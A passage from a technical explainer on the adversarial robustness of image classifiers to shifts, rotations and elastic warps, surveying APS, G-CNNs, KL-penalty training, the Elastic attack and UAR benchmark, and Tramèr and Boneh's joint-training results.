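| APS and widest blur | 100% | 96.25% |

On shifted crops, APS alone did no better than blurring. The change at the border is small at first, but each layer spreads it further into the picture, and it can change which set has the largest norm. These results are for random shifts, so an attacker who tries every shift would find more errors than the right-hand column shows.

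With cyclic padding, APS raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 91.96% to 93.97% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.88% to 67.05% on ImageNet. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the norm that APS uses to choose the set with a learned rule, and keeps the guarantee for cyclic shifts. In a comparison that Shifman and Weiss compiled from published results, a ResNet-18 reached 69.1% accuracy on ImageNet with the learned rule and 67.6% with APS.

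### Rotation-equivariant networks

An ordinary convolutional layer is not equivariant to rotation. A filter that detects vertical edges misses the same edge after a quarter turn, so the network has to learn a separate filter for each orientation. A group-equivariant network (G-CNN) applies every filter in four orientations, 90 degrees apart, and in mirror image. When the image is rotated a quarter turn, the feature maps rotate with it and trade places among the orientations. Averaging over positions and orientations then gives an output that quarter turns do not change.

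That guarantee does not cover a 10-degree rotation, the kind an attacker would use. Harmonic networks (H-Nets) cover all angles in principle. Their filters are complex-valued waves around a centre point, and rotating the input changes the phase of the response but not its magnitude. This holds only approximately on a pixel grid.

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested both designs, along with oriented response networks (ORNs), whose filters rotate during the convolution. They used rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels each way, as well as stAdv, the flow-field attack of Xiao and colleagues. Their success rate is the average share of attacks on a correctly classified picture that fool the network, so it describes typical transformations rather than the worst one.

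| Attack | MNIST: ordinary / H-Net / G-CNN | CIFAR-10: ordinary / G-CNN | ImageNet: ordinary / ORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and shifts | 6.2% / 20.5% / 3.4% | 88.4% / 70.1% | 6.8% / 5.7% |
| Rotations only | 1.2% / 4.8% / 0.9% | 77.9% / 52.1% | 6.5% / 5.4% |
| Shifts only | 2.6% / 17.6% / 1.4% | 88.8% / 66.5% | 3.4% / 4.3% |
| stAdv | 92.6% / 77.7% / 80.1% | 83.4% / 83.1% | not tested |

The G-CNN did better than the ordinary network against every attack, though the difference was negligible against stAdv on CIFAR-10. The H-Net, whose guarantee covers all rotation angles, did worse than the ordinary network against rotations and much worse against shifts.

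The largest differences, on CIFAR-10, are also the least credible. Small shifts fooled the ordinary network 88.8% of the time, whereas the ordinary ResNets of Chaman and Dokmanić changed their label on only about 10% of random shifts of the same size, despite never having trained on shifted pictures. Dumont and colleagues also report that the attacks rarely fooled their network on pictures of birds, and they infer that it had learned especially stable features for that class. Another explanation is that the network labelled nearly every transformed picture "bird", which a fault in preparing those pictures could have caused. The network would then be right on birds and wrong on the other nine classes, or about 90% of pictures, close to the measured 88.8%.

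Yang and colleagues later ran a harder test on a G-CNN for CIFAR-10, using the 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues with rotations up to 30 degrees. The G-CNN's accuracy was 16.85%, compared with 9.52% for an ordinary ResNet-32. Training both networks on random rotations raised their accuracy to 71.64% and 58.29%, respectively. The equivariant design therefore helped, but most of the robustness came from training on rotated images.

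### Penalizing a change of output

Worst-of-10 training asks the network for the right label on a badly transformed picture. It doesn't ask for the same output on the original and the transformed version. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for the difference:

L(f(x'), y) + λ · D(f(x'), f(x)).

Here x is the original picture, y its label, f(x) the network's output and λ the weight of the penalty. In their main version, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two lists of class probabilities,

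D(p, q) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i),

and x' is whichever of ten random transformations gives the largest divergence. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the transformed picture. Both answers are right, but the divergence is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. The penalty pushes the two outputs together before the label changes.

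The table shows results for a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10. The grid is the same as before, and even ordinary training included random shifts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Grid accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random transformations | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Random transformations and KL penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst-of-10 and KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% |

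Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training raised grid accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points. The penalty had a larger effect on random augmentation. With it, training on a single random transformation per picture did better than plain worst-of-10 training, which needs far more computation, and better than the G-CNN trained on random rotations.

Yang and colleagues chose λ by comparing grid accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates the accuracy reported for the penalized networks. However, the penalty improved grid accuracy over a wide range of λ values.

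The paper's best CIFAR-10 network, at 78.93%, used five gradient steps to find harmful transformations during training. This is surprising because gradient steps are a weak attack at test time. Without a penalty, training on gradient-based transformations gave 69.74%, slightly less than worst-of-10.

A coarse grid could miss harmful transformations and so favour one kind of training over another, so Yang and colleagues repeated part of the test on a finer grid of 7,500 combinations, with ten shifts in each direction and 75 angles. Accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28% for a worst-of-10 network, and from 75.89% to 74.58% for a network with a related penalty on the squared distance between logits. The penalized network's lead therefore grew slightly. They did not run this check on the KL version.

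Making a network robust to rotations and shifts may not have to lower its clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough network can have this robustness and still reach the best possible clean accuracy. The proof groups pictures into sets, each containing the transformed versions of one scene. The sets do not overlap, and the label does not depend on which version the network receives, so a network can give one answer for each set without losing accuracy. The argument does not extend to pixel noise in general, because the sets of noisy versions of two pictures can overlap.

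Results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, fit the theorem. Worst-of-10 training with the KL penalty raised grid accuracy from 18.85% to 92.71% and clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13%. House numbers appear at various tilts, so training on rotations also helps the network classify ordinary test pictures. Most CIFAR-10 objects are upright, so the network has to use some of its capacity on orientations that are rare in the clean test set.

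### Straightening the picture first

Another approach is to estimate how a picture has been rotated and shifted, then undo this before classifying it. Yang and colleagues trained one network to make the estimate and another to classify the corrected picture. This reached only 43% to 45% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, partly because transforming a picture twice cuts off more of it. Accuracy was 83% to 84% when they subtracted the estimate from the attacker's transformation and applied only the remainder to the original picture. A real defender could not do this because they receive only the attacked picture.

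Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *Training or Architecture?*, orient each image with a fixed rule instead of a trained estimator. They average the image gradient along two circles around the centre and rotate the image until the average points upwards. The average gradient rotates with the image, so in principle every rotated version ends up in the same orientation.

They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images rotated by every whole degree of a full circle, a much larger range than 30 degrees. Worst-case accuracy was 50.21% with worst-of-10 training, and the penalties of Yang and colleagues raised it only to between 51% and 52%. Straightening combined with random rotations in training reached 71.09%. Its clean accuracy was 85.40%, compared with 93.98% for ordinary training, because straightening discards the information that most objects stand upright.

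Straightening does not give perfect invariance because every rotation has to interpolate between pixels. The choice of interpolation also affects the other defences. Gandikota and colleagues trained the worst-of-10 network with bilinear interpolation. When they rotated the test pictures by copying the nearest pixel instead, its worst-case accuracy fell from 50% to 37%. An attacker who can choose the interpolation method therefore has an option that the three-parameter threat model leaves out.

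Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, add a small network that learns to straighten pictures for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The network predicts a probability distribution for each part of the correction, such as the angle and the scale. The program draws several corrections from these distributions, applies each to the picture and averages the classifier's predictions.

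In one test, a vision transformer classified upright handwritten digits with 98.87% accuracy and rotated ones with 52.95%. Adding the straightening network in front of it raised accuracy on rotated digits to 96.10% but lowered accuracy on upright digits by about 2 points. Straightening had a smaller advantage over ordinary augmentation on photographs. On rotated, rescaled and sheared pictures of European moths, a different transformer had 90.2% accuracy with ordinary training, 95.1% with augmented training and up to 96.5% with straightening.

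These accuracies are averages over large rotations, and nobody searched for the worst angle or attacked the straightening network itself. They show that a modern transformer can fail badly on orientations missing from its training data, but they do not measure how well it resists a small rotation chosen by an attacker.

### Whether scale removes the problem

Shifman and Weiss used their shifted crops of 1,000 ImageNet pictures to test whether a network trained on billions of varied pictures learns to ignore small shifts without any special design. The table gives the share of pictures on which at least one allowed shift changed the result. It includes ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, in a small and a large version. Open-CLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on a very large set of unlabelled images. AFC is an alias-free convolutional network designed to be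 invariant to cyclic shifts.

| Network | Accuracy | Label, 1 pixel | Label, up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt, small | 78.3% | 10.2% | 24.8% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% | 5.7% | 14.4% | 34.4% |
| Open-CLIP | 69.3% | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

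Making a network larger reduces the problem but does not remove it. The large ConvNeXt still changed its label about half as often as the small one. Training on more data did not reliably help, since Open-CLIP changed its label about as often as the much older ResNet-50. This comparison is not exact, because Open-CLIP's accuracy comes from a nearest-neighbour classifier and most of the others' from a linear one. AFC had the most stable labels despite its modest accuracy, although its guarantee does not cover shifts of this kind.

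The last column reports a test of the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes before choosing a label. Shifman and Weiss used the representation to find the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, then checked whether a one-pixel shift changed the match. With DINOv2 and Open-CLIP, the match changed for roughly 40% of pictures. The test is demanding because several pictures of the same class may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change can reorder them. The result matters for image search and other uses that rely on the representation directly, but it overstates the risk of a wrong label.

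In 2025 and 2026, Michaeli and Soudry, Rosenfeld and colleagues, and Wani and colleagues tested vision transformers and vision-language models, with similar results. Shifts still changed some answers, and larger models were not reliably more stable.

For realistic shifts, the crop-selection defence of Shifman and Weiss does come with a guarantee. A 224-pixel picture has 85 possible positions for a 140-pixel crop in each direction. If the highest score is equally likely to fall at any position, the probability that no shift of up to Δ pixels changes the chosen crop is at least

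((85 − 2Δ) / (85 + 2Δ))².

This is 91% for one pixel and 42% for nine. Measured robustness is higher, because a different crop often gets the same label. With DINOv2, some shift of up to nine pixels changed the label on about 10% of pictures. For cyclic shifts, the candidates can also include crops that wrap around the edges. The set of candidates is then the same after every whole-pixel shift, so the label never changes. DINOv2 kept 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet this way without retraining.

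## The Elastic attack and whether pixel-noise training carries over to it

A network that handles every shift correctly can still fail when a picture is bent. Comparing many networks on bending requires a flow-field attack with a hard limit on how far it can warp the image, which stAdv does not have. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced such an attack, called Elastic. The same group's *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) then presented ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that includes Elastic among attacks a defence has not trained on. Networks trained on pixel noise resisted Elastic better than ordinary ones, but mainly when the warps were small. By 2023, large ordinary networks did better than the noise-trained ones.

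### Blurring a bounded field

The attacker starts with a raw field W, which gives each pixel p a horizontal and a vertical component of at most ε pixels:

|W_u(p)| ≤ ε and |W_v(p)| ≤ ε.

A Gaussian filter G, 25 by 25 pixels in size, blurs the raw field, and the blurred field V warps the picture:

V = G ∗ W, x'(p) = x(p + V(p)).

For images 224 pixels wide, the filter's standard deviation is 3 pixels. The attacker runs PGD on the raw field, limiting each component to a budget of ε.

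The filter's weights add up to one, so no component of V can exceed ε either. The attack can shift the whole image by ε pixels, because averaging equal vectors leaves them unchanged, but it can't produce the 40-pixel shift that stAdv doesn't penalize. Raw vectors that point in unrelated directions mostly cancel when averaged, and if only one raw vector is nonzero, its pixel moves by less than 2% of that vector's length. A pixel can therefore move far only if the region around it moves with it.

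The blur also limits roughness. The sharpest change occurs when every raw component is ε on one side of a line and −ε on the other. Adjacent displacements then differ by up to 2ε times the central weight of the one-dimensional filter (0.133), or about 0.27ε. Elastic therefore uses a single parameter to limit both displacement and roughness, as Ruoss and colleagues recommend. At ε = 2, adjacent displacements differ by at most about half a pixel in each component. The larger sizes in the benchmark allow the picture to fold over itself, because at ε = 4 the difference can exceed one pixel, and two neighbouring pixels can then sample the original in reverse order.

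stAdv's smoothness penalty sets no such limits. In Elastic every available field is smooth to a known degree, and the attacker only has to optimise the loss.

### Why the attack takes more steps

For each picture, Kang and colleagues chose a wrong label at random from the other 99 classes and used PGD to push the network towards it. They counted the network as correct if it still gave the right label. During training, Elastic took 30 steps and the other attacks took 10, because Elastic's optimisation problem is harder.

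Interpolation probably explains part of the difficulty. Its derivatives are valid only while the sampling point stays between the same four original pixels. A point that can move up to 8 pixels can cross several of these four-pixel cells, and the slope can change in each. Added noise avoids this problem because it always changes a pixel's value by the amount added.

Even with the extra steps, Kang and colleagues were not confident that they had fully solved the problem. They later found only minor differences between 50-step and 200-step attacks, so running the same search for longer would probably not help much. The search could still have been stuck at a local peak, as happened to the gradient attacks on rotations and shifts, so the accuracies under Elastic are upper bounds on accuracy under the worst allowed warp.

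### The UAR score

A pixel budget of 8/255 and a warp budget of 4 pixels have no common unit. Kang and colleagues compare attacks through the accuracy of networks trained to resist them. Their experiments use ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet, and a ResNet-50. For attack A at size ε, the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that any of their networks trained on A achieves. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a network M is

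UAR(A, M) = 100 · Σ Acc(A, ε_k, M) / Σ ATA(A, ε_k),

where both sums run over six attack sizes and Acc is the network's accuracy under attack. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one that trained on the attack, as OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains.

The reference values for Elastic are:

| Size ε, in pixels | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
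|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |

They add up to 402.3, an average of about 67%. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 24.9 against Elastic, so its accuracies add up to about 100, an average of about 17%. The score does not show how that accuracy is spread over the sizes. A network with 50% accuracy at the two smallest sizes and none at the other four would score 24.9, and so would one with about 17% at every size.

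The small sizes also count for more. The four sizes up to 4 pixels make up 80% of the reference total, so a network that matched the reference on those and failed on every picture at 8 and 16 pixels would still score 80.

Kang and colleagues chose the six sizes by repeatedly doubling ε and keeping the values whose reference accuracies came closest to those for L∞ noise, which is why 1 pixel is missing from the table. Without this matching, a researcher could make an attack look strong by testing it at large sizes. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing unequal ranges, which made Elastic look stronger than it did over the full range.

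The reference values also reduce the computation needed for the test. Evaluating a new network at one distortion size takes about one GPU-hour, compared with at least 192 for training a network against an attack. But the values depend on the dataset. *advex-uar*, the code Kang and colleagues released with the benchmark, gives a reference accuracy of 45.4% for 2-pixel warps on CIFAR-10, against 78.1% on ImageNet-100. Two pixels are 6% of the width of a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 1% of a 224-pixel one.

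### From noise training to warps

In their first experiments, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks against five types of attack over a range of sizes, then tested every network against 32 combinations of attack and size. They compared L2 training at sizes from 300 to 4,800 with L∞ training, the most common choice, at sizes from 1 to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate than the L∞-trained ones under L∞ noise but more accurate under all the other attacks, including Elastic. The choice of norm therefore affects how well noise training carries over to warps.

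In the later benchmark, an L2-trained network appeared to resist small Elastic warps well, but the protection did not extend to large ones. This fits the first-order argument from the section on ADef, which explains why noise training should help against small displacements but gives no reason to expect the same for large ones.

L2 training still raised the average UAR over six attacks (L1 noise, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor) from 14.0 to 50.7. The JPEG attack changes the compressed form of the picture, while Fog, Snow and Gabor overlay fog, snowflakes and striped noise. Kang and colleagues report substantial gains on every attack except Fog.

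As L∞ training got stronger, the L∞ score and the six-attack average rose together up to a training size of 4. From 8 upwards, the L∞ score kept rising but the average fell. A developer who tested only on L∞ noise would have chosen the stronger training and ended up with a network less robust to the other attacks overall. Elastic is only one of the six attacks, so the fall in the average does not by itself show that resistance to warps declined.

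Kang and colleagues also found that scores against the various Lp attacks were highly correlated across networks, so testing on a second kind of Lp noise adds little information. They recommended a more varied test that combines Elastic with L1 noise, Fog and an L2 version of the JPEG attack.

### Gains without adversarial training

AugMix, a training method that mixes several randomly altered versions of each picture, raised a ResNet-50's Elastic score from 24.9 to 38.8 without using any attack, which is a rise in average accuracy from 17% to 26%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 94.2% to 95.1%, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The scores for Fog and Snow rose by almost as much as the Elastic score, so the gain was not specific to warps.

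Other methods helped less. Adding Gaussian noise to small patches of the training pictures gave an Elastic score of 28.2, and training on pictures redrawn in various artistic styles gave 26.0. A much larger network, ResNeXt-101, scored 26.5 with ordinary training and 29.4 after training on about a billion pictures. In these experiments, altering the training pictures in varied ways improved resistance to warps more than using a thousand times as many pictures.

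AugMix did not replace noise training. Its average over the six attacks was 23.2, less than half the 50.7 that L2 training reached.

### Training on noise and warps together

If noise training only partly protects against warps, one remedy is to train on both. Kang and colleagues made a noisy version and a warped version of each picture and updated the network on whichever had the higher loss. The table compares this joint training with training on Elastic alone. Noise sizes are on the 0 to 255 scale and Elastic sizes are in pixels.

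| Training | L∞ score | Elastic score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ at 4 and Elastic at 2 | 68 | 63 |
| L∞ at 8 and Elastic at 4 | 35 | 65 |
| L∞ at 16 and Elastic at 8 | 69 | 43 |
| Elastic at 2 | 37 | 68 |
| Elastic at 4 | 36 | 81 |
| Elastic at 8 | 31 | 91 |

Every jointly trained network scored lower against Elastic than the weakest network trained on Elastic alone. The gap was 5 points at the smallest attack sizes and 48 at the largest. Kang and colleagues describe overfitting as a general problem with joint training, even at moderate attack sizes. An overfitted network resists attacks on its training pictures but not on new ones.

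The smallest setting is still a reasonable compromise for a defender who cares about both attacks. Compared with training on Elastic at 2 pixels alone, it was 5 points worse against Elastic and 31 points better against noise. It needs more computation than noise training, though, because with the usual step counts each batch takes 40 attack steps instead of 10.

The L∞ score of 35 in the second row is hard to explain. The rows above and below it have 68 and 69, although one used weaker noise in training and the other stronger. If the warp had almost always produced the higher loss, the network would have trained very little on noise, and its L∞ score would be close to the 36 from Elastic training alone. But then its Elastic score should have been close to 81, and it was 65. A failed training run or a misprint is also possible.

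Kang and colleagues repeated some of their single-attack experiments with different random seeds and found only minor differences, but this does not show how much joint training varies. The table of three joint runs contains an unexplained gap of more than 30 points, so a difference as small as 63 against 68 means little. The drop from 91 to 43 is better evidence that joint training fails at large sizes, though a repeat would make it more convincing.

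Training on Elastic alone also gave some protection against noise. These networks scored 31 to 37, far below the better jointly trained networks but well above the 2.7 of an undefended ResNet-50. In the ADef experiment on MNIST, by contrast, warp training gave no protection. The benefit of Elastic training shrank as the training warps grew. In their first paper, Kang and colleagues found that training on Elastic at 4 pixels or more generally improved accuracy against warps of that size but reduced it against all the other types of attack. By the calculation above, warps can begin to fold the picture at roughly 4 pixels, so these networks may have used capacity on distortions unlike any the other attacks produce.

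### The 2023 revision

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and expanded the benchmark to 19 attacks, all new except Elastic. They replaced UAR with plain accuracy averaged over eight core attacks, used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

They also changed Elastic's budget to limit the L2 norm of the whole field instead of each component, so the attacker can move some pixels less and others more. For example, in an image 224 pixels wide, an attacker who uses the entire budget on a 16 by 16 patch can make the raw vectors there 14 times as long as in a field that moves every pixel equally. Because of these changes, the new accuracies are not comparable with the 2019 scores.

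The table shows accuracy under the medium Elastic attack with 100 steps, and under L∞ noise of 4/255. ConvNeXt-V2 is a 2023 successor to ConvNeXt, Swin is a 2021 vision transformer, and CutMix is a training method that pastes pieces of one picture into another.

| Network | Clean | L∞ noise | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained at 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% |
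| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2, large | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% |

Noise training nearly tripled the ResNet-50's accuracy under Elastic, but CutMix, which involves no attacks in training, quadrupled it. Part of CutMix's lead comes from its higher clean accuracy. The L∞-trained and CutMix networks both kept a little over a fifth of their clean accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 6%. Kang and colleagues found in 2019 that L2 training had an advantage over L∞ training. That advantage had disappeared for Elastic, although L2 training still gave a better average over the eight attacks (13.9% against 10.0%).

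The two best networks in the table had no adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-huge labelled 42.5% of pictures correctly under Elastic and none under L∞ noise, so a network can be fairly resistant to warps without any robustness to pixel noise. DINOv2's accuracy of 15.3% under noise was measured with a weak attack. When Kaufmann and colleagues used stronger attacks from AutoAttack, it fell to 0.0% even at 2/255.

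Since PGD overestimated DINOv2's resistance to noise, it may also have overestimated its resistance to Elastic, which also uses PGD. This concern applies less to the ConvNeXt-V2-huge result, because PGD easily found harmful noise for that network.

People found the warped pictures much easier than the networks did. In a multiple-choice test on 200 ImageNet classes, the majority answer of four raters was correct for 92.0% of Elastic pictures and 95.4% of unmodified ones. The medium warps therefore rarely destroy the content, and the best networks, at 43%, have much room to improve. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the networks had to choose among 1,000 classes.

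The benchmark's attacks depended on gradient search. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced it with a randomised grid search of 1,000 tries per picture, average accuracy over the eight attacks rose from 7.2% to 74.1%. For rotations and shifts, which have only three parameters to search, grid search works better than gradient search.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether warps designed for one network fool another, using 1,000 pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 75.2% on clean pictures and 62.8% on randomly warped ones. Warps computed on two other ordinary networks lowered its accuracy to between 51% and 53%, and warps computed on a Swin trained against L∞ pixel noise lowered it to 42.5%. The Swin's warps also harmed the other two ordinary networks the most. An attacker without access to the target can therefore do better by designing warps on a noise-trained substitute.

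## Training one network against pixel noise and rotations together

Kang and colleagues found that networks trained on noise and Elastic warps together resisted warps less well than networks trained on warps alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether such a loss is unavoidable for L∞ noise and the rotation-translation attack. They proved that almost no robustness to both is possible in a simple artificial problem. On real images, their jointly trained networks resisted both attacks but lost several points of accuracy.

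### One strong feature among many weak ones

The artificial problem is adapted from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, one strong feature x₀ and d weak features:

x₀ ~ N(y, 1/α²), and x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d.

N(m, s²) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The features stand for the pixels of a picture, and the strong feature has a known position.

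Tramèr and Boneh give a numerical example with α = 2 and d = 200. The strong feature averages +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A weak feature averages only +0.14 or −0.14, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label 56% of the time. But the sum of all 200 weak features averages +28 or −28, with a standard deviation of 14, so its sign also matches the label 97.7% of the time. On clean inputs, a classifier can therefore do equally well using only the strong feature or only the weak ones.

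The noise attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.28. If the label is +1, lowering each weak feature by that amount moves its average from +0.14 to −0.14, which is its average under the other label. The sign of the sum is then wrong 97.7% of the time. The same change lowers the strong feature's average only from 1 to 0.72, and its sign is still right about 92% of the time.

The spatial attacker can swap the strong feature with the value at one of N fixed positions, including its own. Shifts of up to three whole pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. Rearranging the weak features would not help the attacker, because they all have the same distribution. A classifier that reads the sign at the strong feature's usual position then gets a weak value chosen by the attacker, and at least one of the 48 weak values almost always has the wrong sign. To resist this attack, the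 classifier can ignore all 49 positions and add up the other 152 features, which gives the right label about 96% of the time.

The classifier can defend well against either attack alone, but the two defences conflict because it has to rely on the strong feature to resist noise and ignore that feature to resist shifts. It can't pick out the strong feature at its new position, because a value near 1 or −1 doesn't stand out among features with a standard deviation of 1.

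### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 covers every possible classifier, including ones that combine the features in complicated ways. It states that

½ · (error under noise + error under shifts) ≥ ½ − O(1/√N).

A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of ½ under both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh call two attacks mutually exclusive if no classifier can achieve an average error below ½ across the two, and they describe noise and rotation-translation attacks as nearly mutually exclusive.

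The proof compares two attacked inputs with opposite labels. The first has the label +1, and the noise attacker has reversed its weak features, so the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. The second has the label −1, and the spatial attacker has swapped its strong feature with a weak feature whose value is near +1. The strong feature's usual position now holds a value typical of the label +1, while the other features still indicate −1. The displaced strong value looks like another weak feature. The two inputs are almost indistinguishable, so a classifier can't reliably label both correctly.

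If they were perfectly indistinguishable, the accuracies under the two attacks would add up to at most 1, and the average error would be at least ½. But the displaced value leaves a faint statistical trace. The proof shows that this trace shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the attacker gets more positions to use.

### What the theorem implies for 49 positions

The term O(1/√N) is at most c/√N for some constant c once N is large enough, but the theorem does not give c. At N = 49, the bound would be ½ − c/7. With c = 1, the average error would have to be at least 36%, but with c = 3.5, the bound would be zero and rule nothing out. The theorem therefore shows that the conflict becomes nearly total as the range of shifts grows, but not how strong it is for shifts of three pixels.

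Tramèr and Boneh filled this gap with a simulation of 100,000 samples. They estimated that every classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% when α = 2, N = 49 and there are at least 200 weak features. Its accuracies under noise and under shifts can therefore add up to at most 115%. A classifier with 92% accuracy under noise, such as the one that uses only the strong feature, could have at most 23% under shifts.

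This estimate applies only to those settings, and it depends especially on the noise budget. A budget of 2η is enough to make the weak features indicate the wrong label. With a budget of η/2, they would still favour the right label after the attack, and a classifier that ignored the strong feature would have some resistance to both attacks.

### Training on the worse attack or on both

To train a network on real images, Tramèr and Boneh made two attacked versions of every training picture. PGD produced the noisy version, and worst-of-10 search produced the rotated and shifted one. The "max" strategy, which Kang and colleagues also used, trains only on the version with the higher loss. The "avg" strategy trains on both versions and averages their losses. If the noisy version has a loss of 2.0 and the rotated one a loss of 0.4, the max strategy uses only the 2.0, while the avg strategy uses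 1.2, so the network learns from both versions.

The max strategy aims to maximize accuracy against an attacker who picks whichever attack works on each picture, so a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. The avg strategy aims to maximize the mean of the two separate accuracies. Accuracy under both attacks is more relevant to security, since a real attacker would not use an attack that fails when another one works.

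Both strategies compute every attack for every picture, so the amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of attacks. The avg strategy also needs more memory, so on CIFAR-10 Tramèr and Boneh had to halve the number of pictures processed at once and double the number of training steps.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The pixel noise limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, half the usual 8/255. Rotations went up to 30 degrees and shifts up to 3 pixels. A grid search found the worst combination of the two for each of 1,000 test images.

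| Training | Clean | Noise | Rotation and shift | Worse of the two | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, noise | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| MNIST, rotation and shift | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 47.3% |
| MNIST, avg | 99.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| MNIST, max | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
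| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and shift | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, avg | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, max | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% | 72.4% |

Networks trained only on rotations and shifts misclassified every image under the pixel-noise attack, and those trained only on noise kept at most 9% accuracy under rotations and shifts. Training on both attacks removed most of this weakness. On CIFAR-10, it also gave higher accuracy on unmodified images than training on noise alone.

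Tramèr and Boneh measured the trade-off by comparing their networks with an ideal one that does as well against each attack as the best network trained on that attack alone. The ideal network could score at most 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10 against the worse of the two attacks, because that is what the weaker of those specialists scores on its own attack. The max networks scored 83.8% and 65.7%, which is 7.6 and 5.3 points lower. Each figure comes from 1,000 test pictures and has a margin of error of about two to three points, so the small differences between max and avg mean little.

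The ceiling assumes that the pictures a network misclassifies under one attack overlap as much as possible with those it misclassifies under the other. If an ideal network's errors under the two attacks were independent, it would score only 86% on MNIST (0.914 × 0.946) and 59% on CIFAR-10, even with no conflict between the two kinds of robustness. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from pictures that are misclassified under only one attack.

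On CIFAR-10, the max network was 1.4 points less accurate under noise than a network trained only against noise, and 7.3 points less accurate under rotations and shifts than one trained only against those. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.8 and 9.0 points. Joint training therefore mostly reduced spatial robustness. The max strategy may be partly responsible on CIFAR-10, because it trains on whichever attack has the higher loss, and that would often be noise, the harder attack on that dataset. The avg strategy, which always trains on both attacks, lost less accuracy there under rotations and shifts (4.3 points) but more under noise (3.2 points).

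The two attacks also tended to fail on the same pictures. By the table's figures, the CIFAR-10 max network withstood both attacks on 65.7% of pictures, exactly one on 13.4% and neither on 20.9%. If the two attacks' outcomes had been independent, the network would have withstood both on only 52% of pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some pictures are easier to classify robustly whatever the attack.

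On MNIST, training a network against different kinds of noise together was harder than training it against noise and rotations. A network trained on L∞, L1 and L2 noise together was only 52.4% accurate against the worst of the three. This was partly because its gradients were a poor guide for the attacks used in training, so it learned to block those attacks without becoming robust to stronger ones.

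### An attacker who mixes the two attacks

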